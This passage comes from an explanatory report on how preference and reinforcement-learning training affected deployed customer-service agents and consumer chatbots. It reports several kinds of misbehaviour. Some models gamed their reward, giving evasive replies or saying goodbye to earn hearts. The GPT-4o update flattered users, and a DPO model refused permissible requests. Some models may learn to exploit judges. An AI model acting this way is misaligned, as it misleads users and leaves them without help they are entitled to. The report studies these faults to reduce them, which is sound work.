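Here p is precision, or how well the evidence the agent retrieved supports its claims. Coverage, c, is how much of the verified content of the staff reply appears in the agent's answer, and this score is capped if the answer misses the customer's need. The fraction of the relevant document sections that the agent looked up is q. The weight w_rule lowers the reward when the agent breaks service rules, and w_traj lowers it when the output is overlong or malformed.

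Suppose the refund agent makes four claims, three of them supported, and covers half of what the staff reply said. With p at 0.75, c at 0.5 and q at 1, the first part of the formula comes to 0.49 + 0.15 = 0.64. A serious rule violation can lower w_rule to 0.7, which leaves a reward of 0.45. Deleting the unsupported claim would raise p to 1 and the reward to about 0.60, even though the agent would tell the customer nothing new.

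Simpler rewards failed in different ways. When the team rewarded only coverage, a judge flagged 76.7% of answers for hallucination. Rewarding only precision cut this to 24.8%, but the agent addressed the customer's need in only 61.8% of cases, because short, evasive replies were a safe way to earn the reward. When the reward weighted the two equally, the agent almost stopped searching the documents, so the team added the term with q. Doubling that term's weight increased hallucination again, possibly because more answers reached the maximum reward of 1 without being accurate.

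The biggest late improvement came from having assessors review 674 answers. They pointed out faults such as confusing the inviter with the invited friend or ignoring a customer's frustration. The team then replaced a general score for rule-following with ten automatic checks for recurring faults and a separate penalty for missing the customer's need. The agent addressed the need in 70.5% of cases, up from 60.5%, and flagged answers fell from 12.3% to 8.1%.

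GPT-5.5 scored the offline tests and had also supplied judgements during training, so the GRPO agent could have learned to write answers that GPT-5.5 scores highly. However, three other judge models also found that the final GRPO agent hallucinated less than the SFT agent, as did the blind human reviews of live conversations. The absolute hallucination rates are much less certain, because the four judges' estimates for the same GRPO answers ranged from 1.5% to 9.5%.

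### Better style, less automation

The other GRPO agent in the trial was rewarded for answering as a good operator would. Stoianov and colleagues sorted conversations into 15 scenarios and wrote a model answer for each, with blanks for amounts and dates. A judge scored how closely the agent's answer followed the expected steps, level of detail and tone. This score, combined with one for addressing the customer's need, replaced coverage in the reward.

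The style agent learned the behaviour it was rewarded for. When another judge compared its answers with the final agent's against the same templates, the style agent won 74.2% of the comparisons that were not ties. The team had checked this judge against human choices on 1,500 pairs of answers and found reasonable agreement. However, the final agent did better with customers. It automated 84.4% of conversations, compared with 78.6% for the style agent, and reduced operators' time per customer by 28.6% relative to the old bot, compared with 11.0% for the style agent.

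A team that relied on the style score would therefore have deployed the worse agent. Rewarding style may not have caused the worse performance, because the style agent also had an earlier, weaker version of the accuracy and rule-following terms. But the result shows that a judge can agree with people about which answer reads better and still predict poorly which agent will resolve more conversations.

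T-Tech then compared the final GRPO agent with the old bot in an eight-day A/B test with about 17,500 conversations in each group. Automation rose from 63.3% to 80.8%, and operators spent 30.4% less time per customer. Repeat contacts within 48 hours fell from 34.1% to 28.9%, so the gain probably did not come only from customers giving up. Satisfaction ratings were slightly lower, though the difference was not statistically significant.

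This larger test measures the combined effect of the new documents, tools and model, so it is weaker evidence about the effect of training than the smaller trial. Comparing results between separate tests is also risky. The same GRPO agent automated 84.4% of conversations in the first test and 80.8% in the second, a gap of 3.6 points, which is larger than the difference between SFT and GRPO within the first test.

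### Compliance, risk and hallucination at each OlaMind stage

ByteDance's OlaMind customer-service models went through more stages, and Gao and colleagues tested every checkpoint on their own benchmark, OlaBench. A judge model scores compliance with the service policy from 1 to 5. Two other measures count hallucinations, including misuse of retrieved documents, and replies that create a business risk, for example by promising a customer something the platform cannot guarantee.

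Gao and colleagues began with two rounds of SFT. In the first, the model learned reasoning and service strategies that another model had extracted from conversations handled by the company's best human agents. In the second, it learned from filtered and rewritten replies based on those strategies. They then used GRPO to reward dialogue quality, policy compliance, correct tool use and meeting written criteria specific to each instance. They used the resulting model to generate new examples, fine-tuned the original model on them, and ran GRPO again with added penalties for risk and hallucination. The table shows results for the strongest of their three starting models, a proprietary one.

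| Checkpoint | Policy compliance | Business risk | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.33 | 31.1% | 23.7% |
| First SFT | 3.35 | 29.7% | 27.7% |
| Second SFT | 3.43 | 11.1% | 43.9% |
| First GRPO | 4.15 | 13.6% | 38.1% |
| New SFT from the original model | 3.82 | 16.6% | 38.6% |
| Second GRPO | 4.19 | 8.7% | 19.7% |

SFT taught the model to avoid risky promises but made it hallucinate much more. The second round had the same two effects on smaller Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues attribute the high hallucination rate after the first GRPO stage to too much exploration in reinforcement learning. Their figures do not fit this explanation well, because the rate was higher before that stage in all three models.

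In these runs, the first GRPO stage raised the proprietary model's policy compliance by 0.72 points, while SFT, which is often credited with teaching compliance, raised it by only 0.10. GRPO also contributed more than SFT on both smaller models. Gao and colleagues later fine-tuned the original model on examples from the GRPO model, which transferred part of the gain. The fine-tuned model scored 3.82, compared with 3.43 after the earlier SFT.

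The final GRPO stage is the clearest case of one stage correcting a fault left by an earlier one. It almost halved both risk and hallucination compared with the checkpoint it started from. Ablations suggest that the extra reward terms were largely responsible.

| Version of the final model | Policy compliance | Business risk | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | 4.19 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
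| Without the risk reward | 4.17 | 16.2% | 20.5% |
| Without the hallucination reward | 4.19 | 11.3% | 32.7% |
| Without the written criteria | 4.10 | 10.0% | 19.6% |
| One stage of reinforcement learning instead of two | 4.02 | 10.9% | 25.4% |

Without the hallucination reward, the final stage still reduced hallucination from 38.6% to 32.7%, less than a third of the full improvement. Without the risk reward, risk stayed about where it had been before the stage. Improving general service did little to reduce either fault unless the reward penalised that fault directly.

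In the same experiment, a model fine-tuned only on human staff's replies, without the extracted reasoning, had a risk rate of 39.5% and a hallucination rate of 28.1%, both worse than the untrained model's. T-Tech also got poor results when it trained on rewritten staff replies. Real staff conversations were useful to both companies, but only after substantial processing.

The scores call for some caution because the benchmark and the rewards used the same kinds of judge. The hallucination detector agreed with human experts on 82.6% of cases, so part of the improvement could come from the system learning to make errors the detector misses. Separate human checks after launch offer some reassurance, as staff who sampled live conversations each day found hallucinations in fewer than 10% and critical business risks in fewer than 0.05%. Those rates are not comparable with the benchmark results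 because the benchmark concentrates on difficult cases.

### OlaMind's A/B tests

ByteDance tested both the model from the second SFT round and the final model with live users, comparing each with the language-model system in use at the time. The table gives the changes in the share of sessions users marked as resolved and the share passed to a human.

| Service | Model | Sessions | Resolved | Passed to a human |
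|---|---|---|---|---|
| Community support | After SFT | 5,000 | +11.8% | −2.6% |
| Community support | Final | 14,100 | +28.9% | −6.1% |
| Livestream support | After SFT | 17,600 | +8.1% | −1.9% |
| Livestream support | Final | 8,800 | +18.4% | −7.1% |

The final model's gains were more than twice as large as the SFT model's in both services, most likely because the later training stages helped. However, the two models were tested separately, so users were not randomly assigned between them. T-Tech's two results for the same agent show how much such figures can vary, although a difference that large would not explain the whole gap here. The final model also went through three more stages than the SFT model, one of which was SFT, so even a direct trial of the two would not have isolated the effect of reinforcement learning.

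At the SFT checkpoint, all three models hallucinated on at least 43.9% of the benchmark's hallucination cases, yet users marked more sessions as resolved than they had with the old system. The resolution rate may therefore be an unreliable measure of accuracy, because a customer who receives a confident, friendly but false explanation may well be satisfied when the chat ends.

### Five training methods for negotiating hotel prices

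Fliggy, Alibaba's travel-booking service, uses an agent to contact hotel managers and ask them to lower their prices. The agent must follow a fixed sequence of steps, avoid mixing up the several prices for each request, and avoid making promises it cannot keep. In *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared SFT, DPO, PPO, GRPO and their own method, reward-enhanced policy optimisation (REPO), on Qwen3-32B. They had 6,632 training examples, mostly preference pairs annotated by language experts and people who did the job.

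REPO changes the reward rather than the optimiser. A reward model trained on preference pairs supplies the main score. A language-model judge adds points for qualities such as persuasiveness and following the required steps, and simple text rules catch wrong numbers and forbidden terms. Zeng and colleagues add the judge's and rules' points together, limit the total E to between −100 and 100, and use it to scale the main score:

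R = R_model × (1 + E/100) if R_model is positive

R = R_model × (1 − E/100) if R_model is negative

A reply with a main score of 2 gets a total of 3 if E is 50 and 0 if E is −100. A reply with a main score of −2 gets −1 and −4 in the same cases. The limit keeps the added points from outweighing the reward model's score, but it also means that a reply with a positive main score can never have a total below zero, whatever rule it breaks. Training still discourages such a reply when its total is zero if the value model predicted a higher score.

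Three experts agreed on ratings for 30 conversations. The untrained model averaged 3.43 out of 5, DPO 3.80, GRPO 4.30 and REPO 4.63. PPO scored lower than the untrained model. The experts also tested each model on 45 conversations in which an earlier model had gone wrong. The table gives the published percentages as numbers of conversations.

| Method | Fixed cleanly | Fixed with a minor problem | Fixed with a major problem | Not fixed |
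|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 14 | 9 | 19 | 3 |
| DPO | 18 | 10 | 14 | 3 |
| PPO | 15 | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| GRPO | 20 | 6 | 6 | 13 |
| REPO | 34 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

SFT and DPO corrected the original mistake as often as REPO did but frequently introduced another serious one. GRPO produced better conversations on average but failed to correct 13 of the 45 mistakes, more than any other method. A team could therefore rank GRPO above or below DPO, depending on whether the team cared more about typical conversations or known failures.

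REPO has a large lead on the difficult cases, but the test may favour it. The test consisted of failures found in live use, and when Fliggy's staff find such a failure, they add a rule or an example to the judge's instructions. PPO and GRPO had the same learning rate and training budget as REPO, but these settings may suit one method better than another. GRPO also had only three replies per group, too few for a precise average. REPO uses a value model much as PPO does, so PPO's poor result probably reflects its reward and settings more than the algorithm.

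In a live A/B test on 9,653 conversations, Zeng and colleagues compared REPO with Fliggy's older system, which identified what the hotel manager wanted and followed a prepared flow. The share of hotels that replied after the agent's first message rose from 46.7% to 58.9%, and the share of price requests that ended in agreement rose from 19.3% to 25.3%, about the level that human negotiators reach. None of the other trained models took part, because they had failed Fliggy's stability and compliance requirements, so only the expert ratings compare REPO with DPO and GRPO.

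### When DPO made a copilot worse

T-Tech's other system in this group is a copilot that works inside the software its support staff use. It reads the chat and the screen and suggests the next action, such as opening a form, clicking a button or sending a message. The operator can accept the suggestion or do something else. When the operator does something else, that action is recorded as chosen and the copilot's as rejected, which produces a preference pair at almost no cost.

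Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, tried DPO on such pairs. Their 7-billion-parameter SFT model chose the right action 76.0% of the time. Accuracy fell to 70.0% with DPO and to 68.7% with anchored preference optimisation, a related method. Both methods started from the SFT model and were evaluated on the same test, so the drop can reasonably be attributed to the preference stage and its data.

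The preference data had several faults. The team studied 9,370 rejected suggestions and estimated that 37.2% had been acceptable. In those cases, the operator had only softened the wording or made an optional check. The pairs also came only from moments when an operator had intervened, so difficult cases were far more common than in normal work. Many pairs followed the same pattern, such as the operator clicking where the copilot had suggested a message. DPO could then lower its loss by making clicks more likely everywhere, without learning when a click was right.

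The same corrections were useful as demonstrations. When Borovkov and colleagues added 40,000 of them to 170,000 ordinary examples for SFT, accuracy on cases that operators had previously corrected rose from 14.9% to 25.7%, while accuracy on ordinary cases stayed at about 71%. DPO's results cover only ordinary cases, where the loss was too large to accept, so it might still have helped on the difficult ones.

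T-Tech also used the operators' decisions to train a critic, a separate model that estimates whether a suggested action is right. If the estimate is too low, the copilot leaves the decision to a person. In a live test with about 15,500 customers per group, this system cut operators' active time per customer to 139 seconds, from 227 when staff worked alone, and handled 45% of sessions without help. Resolution quality did not change significantly. The deployed system had no DPO or reinforcement learning stage, so its protection against mistakes came from these handovers to staff.

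### Targeted repairs with DPO

DPO has worked better for fixing particular faults. Meituan, a Chinese delivery and local-services company, trains its service model in four stages: further pretraining on service data, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. On one internal measure of satisfaction, where lower is better, SFT on the model's best conversations cut the score from 52.9% to 28.2%. Further training with preference methods, on rewritten versions of its bad conversations, cut it to 25.4%. Repetition fell from 57.4% to 45.1% with SFT, then to 20.3% with the preference training. SFT therefore produced 90% of the gain in satisfaction but only a third of the reduction in repetition.

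In a separate check of Meituan's DPO stage, DPO raised the share of known bad cases that the model handled correctly from 65.5% to 100% for wrong solutions and from 85.0% to 97.5% for hallucinations, but only from 27.8% to 29.6% for failures to offer compensation. The preference pairs had targeted these kinds of mistakes, so the figures show how well DPO repairs known faults but provide little evidence about new ones.

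The evidence for reinforcement learning at Meituan is weaker. On questions from delivery riders, accuracy was 71.35% after SFT and 71.88% after reinforcement learning, a difference of one correct answer in a test of 192. Replacing a reward based on text similarity with a reward model trained to judge dialogue quality raised accuracy from 79.1% to 85.2% but lowered the solution rate from 78.6% to 72.1%. In a live comparison, SFT and reinforcement learning on rewritten replies together raised the overall resolution rate from 46.6% to 52.0%, but the comparison did not measure the effect of each stage separately.

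In *ToolRLA*, Liu (2026), who lists no affiliation, used DPO after GRPO to stop an assistant for financial advisers from making improper remarks that broke no explicit rule. GRPO had already penalised clear violations, such as guaranteeing a return. When asked about a client's withdrawals, the GRPO model reported one of $500,000, then speculated that the client might be losing confidence and advised watching her emotional state. Compliance officers ranked replies to 2,500 sensitive questions, and DPO on the resulting 2,038 pairs trained the model to report only the withdrawal.

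The first DPO run also made the model refuse 8% of requests that it should have answered. Liu then added about 300 pairs that favoured a helpful reply over an overcautious one and raised β from 0.1 to 0.2, which brought the rate down to 1.5%. Because both changes were made together, the contribution of each is unknown.

After DPO, 0.8% of replies on Liu's benchmark violated the rules. Versions trained with simpler GRPO rewards had rates above 6%, but DPO's effect cannot be measured without the rate for the full GRPO model before DPO, which Liu does not give. The live results compare the months before and after the launch without random assignment, and the new assistant replaced a completely different system. These results suggest that advisers found the assistant useful, but they cannot show which training stage was responsible.

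### Which comparisons isolate a training stage

Most of the comparisons that isolate a training stage are offline, while most of the live tests compare whole systems.

| System | Comparison | Where | Main differences between the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-Tech's support agent | SFT and GRPO | Live, randomised | Training method and data, from one starting model |
| T-Tech's support agent | SFT with and without later GRPO | Offline | The GRPO stage and its data |
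| T-Tech's support agent | GRPO and the old bot | Live, randomised | The whole system |
| OlaMind | The final GRPO model and the checkpoint before it | Offline | The GRPO stage and its reward |
| OlaMind | SFT model and final model | Live, in separate tests | Three training stages and the test itself |
| REPO | REPO and the older system | Live | The whole system |
| T-Tech's copilot | SFT with and without later DPO | Offline | The DPO stage and its pairs |
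| ToolRLA | Before and after launch | Live, not randomised | The whole system and the period |

None of these comparisons includes a control model that received an equal amount of further SFT, so some of the effect of GRPO or DPO could come from additional training alone. This is less of a concern for T-Tech's support agent, because the GRPO version had no SFT and still made fewer critical errors.

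Several results recur despite these limits. Reinforcement learning reduced hallucination when the reward was based on checking claims against the evidence, as at T-Tech and ByteDance. DPO helped when experts had chosen pairs that contrasted a known fault with a better reply, and did harm when the pairs came from whatever edits operators happened to make. In the systems that improved most, staff kept reading conversations and turning what they found into new checks, rules or training examples. That work may matter as much as the choice between DPO and GRPO, though no company tested its effect separately.

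The shop with the refund agent could fill the main gap with a live trial of three versions: its SFT model, a copy given more SFT, and a copy given DPO or GRPO. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in critical errors from 3% to 1%, reviewers would need to read about 760 conversations per version, close to the 800 that T-Tech's assessors read. Detecting a rise in automation from 82.2% to 84.4% would take about 4,500 conversations per version. A small shop may not have that many conversations in a month, but it could probably afford to have 760 per version reviewed.

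## Results from consumer chat products in live use

A general chat product has no set task, such as processing a refund or agreeing a price, so its developers judge a new model largely by whether users react well and come back. These signals are plentiful and easy to collect, but users can like a reply that is wrong or merely flatters them. Meta and OpenAI have both described the results of training on such signals.

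### Fifteen generations of Meta's chat characters

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta built all 15 from Llama 3.1 70B between January 2024 and April 2025, the first seven before the public launch.

Each new generation of the model is developed from conversations people had with the previous one. Annotators compare replies, and Meta trains reward models on their choices. Candidate models then generate several replies to a sample of user messages, and the highest-scoring reply becomes a demonstration if its score is high enough. SFT uses these demonstrations along with safety data, tool-use examples and older Llama data. A short DPO stage follows, which Nie and colleagues treat as "a small patch for urgent safety and style fixes". Online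 reinforcement learning then concentrates on engagement, again using the reward model to score replies.

Reward models quickly go out of date. One trained on data up to September 2024 picked the preferred reply in 72.5% of September's test pairs but only 57.2% of October's. Adding October's data to the training set raised accuracy on October's pairs to 72.1%.

Meta tested each new model for seven days on randomly assigned users. It measured engagement breadth (the average share of the test's time periods in which a user was active) and depth (the total activity per active user). Seven of the eight models released after the launch raised both, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. Breadth is the more trustworthy measure because it counts everyone in the randomised groups. A model that attracted more occasional users could lower depth even if nobody used it less.

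The headline gains in following instructions are weaker evidence about live training. Nie and colleagues report a rise from 59.2% to 84.8%, but 84.8% is the IFEval score of version 7, which preceded the launch. The Llama model it started from scored 87.5%. In their detailed results, version 2 scored about 75%, so it is unclear which version scored 59.2%. Violations of a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, according to a language-model judge. On a broader set of prompts, they fell from about 27% to 16% over all 15 versions.

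### How Meta recognised overfitting

Version 12 was the exception among the eight releases, leaving breadth almost unchanged and cutting depth by 2.9%. Before each release, Meta checks how often its reward models score the new model's replies higher than the old one's. On user conversations, the reward model scored version 12 higher for 70.7% of prompts, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On internal test chats, the figure was only 43.7%. Emoji use had also risen sharply.

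This is the over-optimisation described earlier, now seen with real users. The offline figures showed signs of it, but Meta recognised them only after the live test had failed. Meta now aims for a reward-model win rate of about 60%, keeps it below 65%, and treats a gap between the two sets of prompts as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within these limits, and engagement rose again. One failure in eight releases is little evidence for the exact limit, so another team would have to find its own.

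Removing emojis from the reward model's input did not solve that problem. In a separate experiment, the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier turns. Meta therefore also cleans the conversations it uses as training prompts.

None of the published A/B tests compares the SFT model with the same model after DPO or reinforcement learning, so each stage's separate effect on users is unknown. In the tests, GRPO produced 1.52% more breadth than online DPO when both started from the same checkpoint and data. Using prompts from the latest model's conversations instead of older ones added 1.6% to breadth and 10.6% to depth. Letting users ask for pictures added 1.7% to breadth, about as much as switching from online DPO to GRPO, so some of the long-term growth came from new features.

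### Hearts and thumbs as rewards

Another Meta team, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), used reactions directly as a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they trained a reward model to predict whether a reply from the Meta AI assistant would receive a heart, as only about 0.1% of replies do. Across ten earlier models, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live use. But Meta had not trained any of those models to earn hearts, so the correlation does not show that the score would remain reliable once a model was trained to maximise it.

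Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama 3 70B model, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety the same and varying the weight on hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from live users | Helpfulness score, offline | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

At the higher weight, the model received about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. People often give a heart as they leave a conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye, and in some chats it did so at every turn. Both heart-trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions. That would be a serious fault in a refund agent, which needs to ask for an order number.

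The 28% increase is unlikely to be due to chance, but the p-value of 0.034 overstates the evidence for the 9.7% result because the calculation treats a million prompts per group as independent, although one person may send many of them.

Nie and colleagues found similar problems with thumbs-up ratings. Users tend to leave clarifying questions unrated and rate the final answer, so a model that predicts ratings scores long answers above questions. Users also tend to rate at the end of a chat, where thanks and flattery are common. The model can also predict ratings from the kind of conversation or the user's earlier mood instead of from the reply itself. Meta therefore kept these predictions out of reinforcement learning for its characters. It used only two of them, for a thumbs-up and for the user continuing within ten minutes, to help rank candidate demonstrations for SFT.

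### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to GPT-4o added a reinforcement learning reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, and also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

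A shorter post published a few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither post reports a test that removes the new reward and leaves the other changes in place, and the longer one describes its explanation as an early assessment. Thumbs ratings are a plausible cause, but how much they contributed is unknown. Neither post names the reinforcement learning algorithm, so the case is not evidence for or against PPO.

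OpenAI's offline tests looked good because none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The safety tests focused on malicious users, but the people at risk here were ordinary users asking for advice. The A/B test looked good because the small group who tried the model liked it. That test counted thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it relied partly on the same kind of signal that OpenAI had just added to the reward. A model that had learned to win approval would therefore score well on both the test and the reward.

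Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI launched it anyway because of positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. On Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt as a stopgap, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy tests to its launch process and said that behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block a launch even when A/B results were good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, introduce an optional early trial for volunteers, and collect feedback in ways that reflect long-term satisfaction.

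### How preference training can increase sycophancy

The GPT-4o case fits a common belief that preference training makes models sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this should happen. Suppose a customer wrongly insists that the shop's rules allow a refund to a new card, and the SFT model agrees with her 20% of the time. If agreeing replies score 0.1 higher than corrections and the KL penalty β is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by e, and the rate rises to about 40%. With the same scores, a starting rate of 1% would rise only to 2.7%, so the increase is smaller when the SFT model rarely agrees with false claims. If corrections score 0.1 higher instead, the 20% rate falls to about 8%.

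Shapira and colleagues tested whether public reward models score agreeing or correcting replies higher when a user suggests a wrong answer. They generated 64 replies of each kind per question. The agreeing replies had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions, and the share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" Picking the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy on the questions where agreeing replies had the higher average and reduced it on the rest. A model trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than its SFT counterpart.

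The reward models' bias towards validating replies starts with the people who compare the replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much replies validated the user in three sets of human comparisons. In all three, people preferred the more validating reply in a larger share of pairs than the less validating one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, though ties were the most common result in each set. Agreement was often appropriate, for example when the user's claim was true.

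The gap was much larger in some cases where the user was wrong. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, which recruits annotators from five countries. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that people reward agreement more when they rate answers to their own prompts, partly because they hold the mistaken belief themselves. The contrast fits this conjecture, though the datasets differ in other ways. If the conjecture is right, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings should be especially likely to favour agreement.

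*ELEPHANT* (2025) found a milder pattern in 1,404 requests for personal advice. Preferred replies offered more emotional validation and less direct guidance, but were no more likely to accept the user's framing.

### Sycophancy at each checkpoint

Earlier training stages may already have taught a model sycophancy, so biased preference data does not show how much the preference stage adds in practice. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested checkpoints of three open models on agreement with users' opinions, validation in personal advice, and resistance to repeated challenges. The preference stage raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The SFT model's sycophancy score was already at least 92% of the score after preference training.

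The table shows how often each model abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back with increasingly forceful arguments.

| Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

SFT made all three models more resistant to this pressure, and preference training helped two of them further. On the other two tests, SFT made every model more sycophantic. A model can therefore become less likely to abandon a correct answer but more likely to endorse a user's opinions. The largest rise after SFT, 11.7 points for Olmo 3 on the opinion test, came from the reinforcement learning stage after DPO.

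These results weaken the claim that preference training is the main cause of sycophancy, but it may still contribute. SmolLM3 already agreed with users' opinions 91.8% of the time after SFT, so a later stage could not have raised the rate much. In a study described in an earlier section, DPO more than doubled Olmo 3 7B's rate of sycophantic agreement. Yang and colleagues found rises of only 2 to 4 points for Olmo at that stage, probably because their tests measured different behaviour.

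Filtering the DPO data may do little to reduce sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that sycophancy grew with the number of randomly chosen training pairs and reached its full level at about 75,000, less than 30% of the dataset. This suggests that many ordinary pairs each contribute a little.

Automated judges can also increase sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than models trained on rubrics that played down the same values. They chose values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. Without any training, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate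 agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models. Teams should therefore test for sycophancy with the product's memory features switched on.

### Training against sycophancy

Targeted training can reduce sycophancy without preference optimisation. In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers used SFT on synthetic examples in which the model disagreed with users' incorrect claims. This reduced sycophancy on new prompts without harming general performance.

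For RLHF, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a reply agrees with a false claim. In the refund example, a penalty of 0.1 would cancel the reward model's preference and keep the rate of agreement at 20%. They prove that the right penalty stops sycophancy from rising while changing the RLHF policy as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. Earlier work they cite reduced sycophancy by applying a similar penalty when choosing the best of several replies. The penalty requires a detector for false user claims, and the model could learn during training to exploit the detector's errors.

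*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses a scoring rule called Bayesian truth serum, which does not require a known right answer. Each reply in a group includes an answer and a prediction of how the others will answer, and answers that are more common than predicted score well. Under the paper's assumptions, honest replies score higher on average than sycophantic ones if the group is large enough, but this does not prove that training will produce an honest model.

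Ordinary DPO struggles when the right response is sometimes to agree. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) tested a DPO variant on open-ended advice questions, where the goal was to endorse users' actions as often as people do. Training improved the DPO objective and changed which users the model endorsed, but barely changed how often it endorsed users overall. On prompts that always called for criticism, the paper's own method, PlurPO, did significantly better than the DPO variant.

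### DPO on simulated failures

Slingshot AI tried using DPO to fix faults in Ash, its mental health chatbot. In *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025), the company describes how it trained a user simulator on real conversations and used it to generate examples of the chatbot's faults. It then fine-tuned three chatbot models with DPO on this synthetic data to reduce the share of messages containing an issue, such as an unempathetic reply. The table shows this share before and after DPO.

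| Chatbot based on | Simulated users | Live users | p-value, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 2.65% → 3.25% | 2.71% → 3.56% | 0.001 |
| Llama | 2.42% → 2.87% | 2.32% → 2.64% | 0.178 |
| GPT | 1.78% → 2.13% | 1.54% → 1.42% | 0.511 |

With live users, the issue rate clearly rose for the Qwen model. The changes for the other two models, including a slight fall for the GPT model, could be due to chance. DPO therefore failed at its purpose in all three, but the evidence of harm is strong only for Qwen. As with T-Tech's copilot, the preference data are a likely cause, but Zhu and colleagues do not test this.

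GPT-5 identified the issues, but in a separate check a human reviewer agreed with only 45.2% of those it flagged. GPT-5 scored both versions, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the rates themselves, unless DPO changed the chatbot's style in a way that triggered more false alarms.

The simulator was more useful for testing than for training. When Zhu and colleagues replayed the experiment with simulated users, the issue rate rose significantly for all three models. That test would have wrongly flagged the GPT model, but it would also have stopped Slingshot from giving live users a worse Qwen model. Zhu and colleagues ran the test after the live experiment, so it was not a true forecast. Later versions of the simulator were trained to be harder to tell from real users. Across 14 chatbots, the issue rates they produced correlated with live issue rates at up to 0.82, compared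 with 0.53 for the version used here.

### Choosing signals and deciding when to stop

A signal is a poor independent check on a model that was trained on it, so a team should decide before training which signals to use as rewards and which to keep for evaluation.

| Signal | Suggested use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons by trained reviewers | Main reward | Reviewers can check the reply against the rules |
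| Thumbs-down | Find conversations for review | It often marks a real failure, but also a correct refusal |
| Thumbs-up and hearts | Monitor, or use lightly to rank demonstrations | They favour flattery and goodbyes |
| Continuing the conversation | Monitor | The user may be enjoying the chat or may still need help |
| Return visits and repeat contacts | Monitor | They arrive too late to credit a single reply |

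The same signal can mean different things in different products. A customer who returns to a chat character the next day probably enjoyed the conversation, while one who returns to a refund agent probably still has a problem. Nie and colleagues list no measure of sycophancy among their main metrics, so some of Meta's gains in engagement could have come from flattery. A team that trains on reactions could count them only when a reply already scores well for helpfulness, as Han and colleagues suggest.

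The refund shop should stop training when it sees the warning signs already described for PPO, or when the scores from reward models trained on different data begin to diverge. Before release, it should test whether the agent accepts a false claim about the refund rule when a customer repeats it. If the new agent does so more often than the current one, the shop should not release it, even if customers in the A/B test prefer it.

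Small tests also miss rare harms. If a serious failure occurs once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 5,000 conversations has about a 61% chance of containing none. The shop should release the agent gradually, keep the previous version ready to restore, and decide in advance what would trigger a rollback. Changing the system prompt may reduce the harm while the shop restores the old version, as it did at OpenAI.
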